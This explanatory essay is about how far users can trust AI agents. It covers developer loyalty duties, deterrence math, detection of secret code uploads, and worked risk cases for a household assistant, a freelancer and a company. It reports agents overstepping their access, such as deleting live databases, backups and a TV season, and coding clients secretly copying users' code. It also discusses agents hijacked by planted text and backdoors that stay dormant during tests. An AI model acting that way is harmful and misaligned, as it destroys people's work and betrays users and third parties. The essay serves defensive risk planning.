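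Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have little power over how developers contain a model before release.

Either way, the case has limited bearing on the programmer's data. The Commission is asking how companies secure, evaluate and monitor their models, while data-protection authorities would handle an upload by the client, like Grok Build's.

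### A duty of loyalty

An estate agent selling a house owes the seller care and loyalty. Care means doing the job competently. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains loyalty as putting the client's interests ahead of one's own. Some legal scholars think a similar duty should apply to AI agents. Since software cannot pay damages, the duty would have to bind the developer.

A duty of loyalty requires more than a duty of care. Suppose the programmer's agent has to choose a web host, and its developer's own service costs $40 a month while an equally good rival costs $30. If the agent picks the $40 service, it has acted competently but disloyally, unless the developer told her about its interest and she agreed. Similarly, a developer that secretly copies her project and guards the copy well may satisfy a duty of care while breaking a duty of loyalty.

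A breach of loyalty also has a stronger remedy. A disloyal human agent may have to hand over the profit from the breach even if the client lost nothing. This matters for secret uploads, because a user whose code sits on someone else's server can rarely prove a financial loss.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses the law on human agents mainly to analyse what can go wrong. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will be enough. As *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarizes the argument, rewards, penalties and oversight designed for people may not work on AI agents, and it is hard to establish what an AI agent knows or how far its authority extends. Kolt therefore proposes making it easier to see what agents do and dividing liability among those who design, operate and use them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) goes further, arguing that developers should train agents to be loyal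 to their users except where that would break the law.

The Loyal Agents project, a collaboration between Stanford University and the nonprofit Consumer Reports, is developing ways to build and assess agents that put consumers' interests first. Consumer Reports is well suited to testing these agents because it already buys products anonymously in shops, so manufacturers cannot send it special versions.

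One objection to strict loyalty is that a user's wishes can conflict with other people's interests. An agent might, for example, help a seller hide a keyboard's faults from a buyer. The exception for breaking the law covers outright fraud but not everything a decent assistant would refuse to do. *AI Agents and the Law* treats a developer's own definition of harmlessness as a possible breach of loyalty. That seems too strict when the developer has announced its limits in advance and the user can go elsewhere.

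A developer may also serve both sides of a deal. If the buyer and the seller on Facebook Marketplace both use Muse, Meta cannot get the best price for each of them. Estate agents face the same conflict, and the law commonly requires them to disclose it and get both sides' consent.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a broader objection to a similar proposal for online platforms. They argued that a company can't be loyal to its users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders and its profits depend on exploiting users' data. This is less of a problem when an agent's developer earns its money from subscriptions rather than from advertising or sales commissions. Disloyalty would also be hard to prove. A programmer who ends up with the $40 host is unlikely to learn that the agent favored it on purpose, so a duty of loyalty would need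 better detection to be effective.

### When misconduct pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that penalties deter by making the expected cost of an offence greater than the gain. For a developer, misconduct pays when

*G* > *p* × (*F* + *L*),

where *G* is the gain, *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty and *L* is the profit from lost business. Suppose secretly collected code is worth $5 million to a developer, and discovery would cost it $20 million in total. The chance of detection must then exceed 5 / 20 = 25% to deter it.

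| If discovery happens | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| The developer loses $20 million | Above 25% |
| It loses $12 million in business, and half the time also pays an $8 million fine | Above 31% |
| It loses $20 million and also has to give up the $5 million gain | Above 20% |
| It loses only $4 million | No chance is high enough |

The third case resembles an order to delete a model or hand over a profit. Such orders help because the developer can no longer just pay a penalty and keep the data.

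The calculation applies best to a company that plans its misconduct. Grok Build's and ZCode's uploads look more like careless decisions by engineers who probably never estimated a fine. Penalties can still help prevent such uploads if they worry managers enough to ask what their own client software sends.

### What the known cases show about detection

In 2026 individuals found Grok Build's and ZCode's uploads and Claude Code's hidden marker, mostly with free tools and in their own time. Security companies find cases too. Schneier on Security's *ai coding assistants secretly copying all code to china* (2026) includes a reader's summary of how the firm Koi identified two coding extensions that harvested users' files. So a developer that hides something in a widely used client risks being found out, even if no regulator is looking.

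The chance of detection can't be estimated from these cases because nobody knows how many others remain hidden. Outsiders caught 100% of that year's cases if the three found by individuals were the only ones, but just 10% if there were 30. With a $5 million gain and a $20 million loss if caught, deterrence would require a chance of detection above 25%, which means fewer than 12 cases in total.

The known cases were the easier ones to find, because they involved popular programs and left traces on users' own machines. The chance of detection could therefore be high for uploads and close to zero for misuse on a server.

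Researchers could estimate the rate for uploads by having two teams test the same agents separately. If one team found six secret uploads, the other found five, and three appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. Together the teams would have found eight, leaving about two undiscovered. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all uploads are equally easy to find. Both teams would miss well-hidden uploads, so the true total would probably be higher.

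### How much reputation adds

Lost business can hurt a company far more than a fine. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that when regulators caught US companies misstating their accounts, the damage to the companies' reputations was more than seven times all the legal penalties combined. But Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules lost little beyond the legal costs. A likely reason is that investors stop dealing with a company that cheated them, whereas the people harmed by a company's pollution are often not its customers.

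A secret upload harms both the programmer who uses the agent and the shop's customers, whose records may be in the repository. The programmer can cancel her subscription, and a large company can do much more by banning the agent at work, as Alibaba did with Claude Code. But the shop's customers have no subscription to cancel and may never learn which agent the shop used.

ZCode has survived its scandal so far. Z.ai immediately compensated users with one extra reset of their weekly usage allowance. In late November, Amplifying's index of coding agents still listed ZCode as active and ranked it tenth overall. The index relies partly on public code that credits the agent, so it cannot show how many businesses left or how large ZCode would have been without the scandal. Users who wanted to leave also had few alternatives free of scandal, since Grok Build and Claude Code had both been through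 scandals that summer.

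## Three worked cases of how much trust remains

A user who can't count on fines or lost business to keep a developer honest still has to decide what its agent may reach. She can do this in five steps:

1. List everything the agent can reach, including what it could reach by combining two permissions.
2. For each item, list the routes to harm: the developer misuses it, an outsider hijacks the agent, or the agent makes a mistake.
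3. Cross out the routes that her own controls block, counting only controls that the developer can't switch off.
4. Mark the routes she would notice in time to limit the damage.
5. Work out who would pay for the rest, and how much.

The harm left after the fifth step is the remaining trust.

Users can easily overestimate how much detection protects them. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code destroyed his work at that speed, about 470 files a second. Someone who took ten seconds to notice and stop it would have lost thousands of files. Prompt, honest reporting may not help either. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The model reported the loss and admitted fault, but the backups restored only part of the data.

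Compensation has a similar limit, because a payment can replace lost money but can't make a leaked secret private again.

### Average losses and ruinous ones

To compare the routes, she can estimate what each costs in an average year. If route *i* has a yearly probability *pᵢ*, her controls block a share *bᵢ* of the harm, and the loss is *Lᵢ*, then

expected yearly loss = Σ *pᵢ* × (1 − *bᵢ*) × *Lᵢ*.

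A 1% yearly chance of losing $500,000 costs 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000 a year on average. Blocking 90% of it leaves $500.

These numbers are invented, as are the probabilities and losses in the three cases that follow, because real ones are hard to find. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 incidents in which agents did damage without any attacker, but calculating a yearly probability from that count would require knowing how many agents were running.

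Computer security has long used this kind of estimate. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* multiplies an asset's value by the share of it that one incident would destroy and by the expected number of incidents a year. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) adapts this to agents by multiplying each threat's likelihood, its impact and the exposure left after controls, then adding up the results.

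"Blocking 90%" can mean two things. A control that stops nine in ten incidents leaves a 0.1% annual chance of losing $500,000, while one that stops no incidents but cuts the damage from each by 90% leaves a 1% annual chance of losing $50,000. Both average $500 a year, but a small shop might survive only the smaller loss.

An average also doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. Risky Thinking's *annualized loss expectancy* gives the example of a $10,000 loss that happens on average once every two years, for an expected loss of $5,000 a year, although no year will cost exactly that. If the losses occur independently, about 61% of years will have none, 30% will have one and 9% will have two or more.

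She therefore needs a separate rule against granting any access that could cause a loss she could not survive or undo, however unlikely that loss seems. *A Policy Algebra* similarly uses risk only to rank the actions that its fixed rules already allow, never to relax the rules. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on agents' permissions, scores an action by the worst of its three ratings, for confidentiality, reversibility and scope. An action that exposes a secret therefore gets a high score even if it affects only one user.

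### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose the shop's programmer relies on her agent's built-in sandbox, its session log and its developer's security certificate. All three depend on the developer, so a dishonest developer could use one update to disable the sandbox and falsify the log while the certificate remained valid.

The difference this makes can be large. Say each safeguard misses 10% of harmful events. If they failed independently, all three would miss only 0.1³ = 0.1%. But suppose 5% of harmful events start with the developer, or with somebody who has broken into its build system, and that all three safeguards miss every one of those. Together they then miss

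0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%,

which is about 50 times as many. A fourth safeguard from the same developer would only bring this down to 5.0%. A firewall that the programmer controls, and that misses 10% of events whoever causes them, would bring it down to 0.5%.

She can check for this by writing down who could disable or falsify each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Who could disable or falsify it |
|---|---|
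| The agent's built-in sandbox | The developer |
| The session log written by the agent's client | The developer, or the agent if it runs under her account |
| A certificate | The developer, by choosing what the auditor sees |
| A second agent that reviews the first, using the same model | The model's maker |
| Her own container and firewall | Whoever controls her operating system |
| A backup on an unplugged disk | Somebody with access to the disk |

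Safeguards with the same party's name beside them count as one protection against that party. The same rule applies to her own controls, because a container and a firewall on the same laptop both fail if an attacker takes over the operating system. Her controls are still separate from the developer's safeguards.

### A household assistant with email and payments

Suppose a woman in the United States wants a consumer assistant to sort her email and pay her bills, which would save her about $150 a year in time and late fees. The easiest arrangement is to give it access to her whole mailbox and the login to a bank account holding $20,000. The assistant might pay the wrong person, or pay a fake invoice that a hijacker sent. Say there is a 1% chance each year that such errors empty the account.

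It is unclear whether her bank would have to refund her. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains that a US consumer who reports a stolen card or access code within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. After that, the consumer can lose up to $500, and if the theft is still unreported 60 days after the bank sends the statement, there is no limit on later losses. A bank can't raise these amounts by contract or because the customer was careless.

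The limits cover only unauthorized transfers. The definition on eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal regulations, excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave access, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer make them. Banks have begun to treat agents similarly. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* states that from 24 November 2026 the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, reports that under the terms customers are also responsible when someone has manipulated the agent, and are expected to keep proof that they cancelled its access.

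A customer could argue that software is not a "person", or that a hijacked agent had no authority to pay anyone. She might win, since the bank's terms are subject to the law. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether such terms are unfair. But she can decide without settling the legal question.

| Account the assistant can use | Expected yearly loss if the bank refunds all but $50 | If the bank refunds nothing |
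|---|---|---|
| Main account, $20,000 | $0.50 | $200 |
| Separate account, $300 | $0.50 | $3 |

With the main account, the assistant is worth having only if the bank refunds her losses, since otherwise she bears an average loss of $200 to save $150. With the separate account, she can go ahead either way. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, a security executive similarly recommends a dedicated account with a limited balance and instant alerts. Her separate account limits the assistant's spending to $300 only if the account has no overdraft and does not draw automatically on her savings.

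Some banks have made part of the decision for her. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts, though customers can share read-only information with certain providers. JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside agents, and Bank of America is limiting them while it works out who is liable for their payments. The banks also have a commercial motive, because agents could move idle deposits to accounts that pay more. An economist at the investment firm Apollo estimated that paying 3% on such deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. That is a reason to be skeptical when banks warn about agents. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) describes one such warning, which a group of banks issued in September over exposed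 card details. Read-only access is still a sensible default, whatever the banks' motives.

A credit card protects her only partly. Guidance from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, says a cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorized use. But if an assistant has her permission to buy and buys the wrong thing, the purchase probably doesn't count as unauthorized. Kiplinger says that only American Express currently covers mistaken purchases by AI. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized, so she should also keep her own copy of what she asked for.

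Websites send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read her whole inbox and use a browser could take over many of her other accounts, including one at a bank that blocks agents.

It also holds years of messages from other people. Her sister may have written about an illness, and a friend may have sent a new address after leaving a violent partner. These people didn't choose the assistant and may not know she uses one, and her calculation leaves out what they could lose. They are also good targets for a hijacker, since they would be more likely to pay a false invoice sent from her address.

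She should therefore give the assistant the $300 account and a second mailbox to which she forwards bills and appointments, and let it draft replies. She should not give it the main bank login, the full mailbox or permission to send messages without her approval. Before granting any access, she should read her bank's terms on agents and check whether the developer publishes how often outside content succeeds in hijacking the assistant. She would still be trusting the developer with $300 and whatever she forwards, so she should not forward other people's private information.

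### A freelance programmer working on other businesses' code

A freelance programmer who uses an agent mostly puts other people's property at risk. Suppose he maintains software for five businesses on one laptop and gives each project its own container, with a test system, no live credentials and a backup that the agent can't reach. Text planted in one project then can't steer the agent into another. But the containers don't protect the businesses from the agent's developer. If the agent's client software copies every project it finds, it will copy each of the five when he works on it.

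Even an honest client program has to send code to a remote model. Suppose that, for one of these businesses, the agent saves him 60 hours a year, worth $3,000, and the code has a 1% yearly chance of leaking from a server. His contract with the business caps his liability to it at $10,000. The agent's developer would owe him at most about a year of subscription fees, which is too little to change the result.

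| Loss to the business if its code leaks | His expected yearly loss | The business's expected yearly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100 | $900 | $1,000 |
| $500,000 | $100 | $4,900 | $5,000 |

With a $100,000 loss, the saving exceeds the total risk, so the agent is worth using if the business agrees. With a $500,000 loss, the risk exceeds the saving and he should not send the code to a remote model. His own expected loss is $100 either way, so if he counted only that, he would use the agent in both cases and leave the business with nearly all the risk.

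The business also can't easily protect itself, because it can't see his container settings or the agent's traffic and may not even know that he uses an agent. He should tell it which developer and model supplier would receive its code and how long each would keep it, and get its permission in writing. A business with a valuable secret might refuse, or ask him to use a local model. If it has already forbidden him to share its code with anyone, every request to a remote model would break that rule, however honest the developer is.

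With permission, he can give the agent a copy of the project, invented test records and access to the few network addresses it needs. He should not give it live credentials, real customer records or any way to publish files. Besides the written permission, he should first get the results of a planted-file test of the version he will use, and restore a project from his backup to prove that it works. The business must still trust the developer with the code, and trust him to notice flaws in what the agent writes.

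### A company whose agents run live systems

In a company, even the first step is difficult, because there may be no employee who knows everything an agent can reach. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes how separately approved permissions can add up to access that nobody approved as a whole. If one team lets an agent read customer records and another lets it send email, the agent can email the customer list to a stranger. The paper also warns about agents that keep their access after a project ends.

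*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) adds that a shared agent can give employees more access than they have themselves. An employee who is not allowed to open a project can ask the agent to fetch the project's contents. An attacker who takes over that employee's account can do the same, so the list has to cover everything the agent can reach, not just what its users can open themselves.

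Suppose agents that repair and update a company's live systems would save it $400,000 a year. Losing the main database and every backup would cost $20 million, and the company could survive a loss of at most $5 million. If the chance of such an accident is 1% a year, the expected yearly loss is $200,000, or half the saving. The company would come out ahead on average, but it should refuse to use the agents because it would have nearly a 10% chance of going out of business within ten years.

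Suppose instead that the backups are in an account no agent can reach. The same accident might cost $600,000 in downtime and lost orders, for an expected loss of $6,000 a year, which the company can accept. The decision depends on whether an agent can reach the backups, and companies do get this wrong. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. *IA elimina base de datos de una empresa en 9 segundos* (Morales, 2026) reports that the backups were deleted too.

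A long trial of the agent can't safely replace separate backups. If the agent makes 1,000 changes to a copy of the system without a serious error, the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At 10,000 live changes a year, that rate would still allow up to 30 serious errors a year. The company would need about three million trial changes without a serious error to show that the yearly chance of even one is below 1%. Those trials would also have to resemble live work, and they would not reveal a backdoor that stays dormant during tests.

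| Access | Decision | Evidence to demand first |
|---|---|---|
| Read error logs | Grant, with names and keys removed | A search of recent logs that finds neither |
| Change live code | Grant, if an engineer reviews each change | A practised way to restore the previous version |
| Read customer records | Grant a limited number a day, to agents that cannot send anything out | A test showing that the database enforces the limit |
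| Delete or restructure the live database | Refuse; an engineer runs the agent's proposal | No trial is long enough |
| Reach backups or create credentials | Refuse | No trial is long enough |

The daily limit on records exists because harmless steps can add up to a serious leak. Reading one customer's record is part of the agent's job, but by the time it has read 50,000, it has copied the database. *RATION* (2026) proposes controlling agents according to the risk they accumulate over a whole task. In its tests, this substantially improved security while still letting the agents do their work, but all the tests were in simulated or enclosed environments.

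Under these rules, the company still trusts the developer with its code and the records that agents read each day. It also relies on its engineers to spot a harmful change among many good ones, which will get harder as the agents make more changes.

Other people can lose a great deal when a company gets this wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season of the Swedish series *The Challenge*. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* reports that the premiere had to be postponed and that "hundreds of days" of production work were lost. The editors and the presenter probably had no say in what the agent could reach.

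A company's customers are in the same position with their records. The $5 million limit in the example protects the company from bankruptcy, but it would still allow a leak that costs 50,000 customers $80 each, or $4 million in total. The company should therefore set a second limit on the losses its agents could cause other people, and count those losses in full even where its contracts would let it avoid paying.
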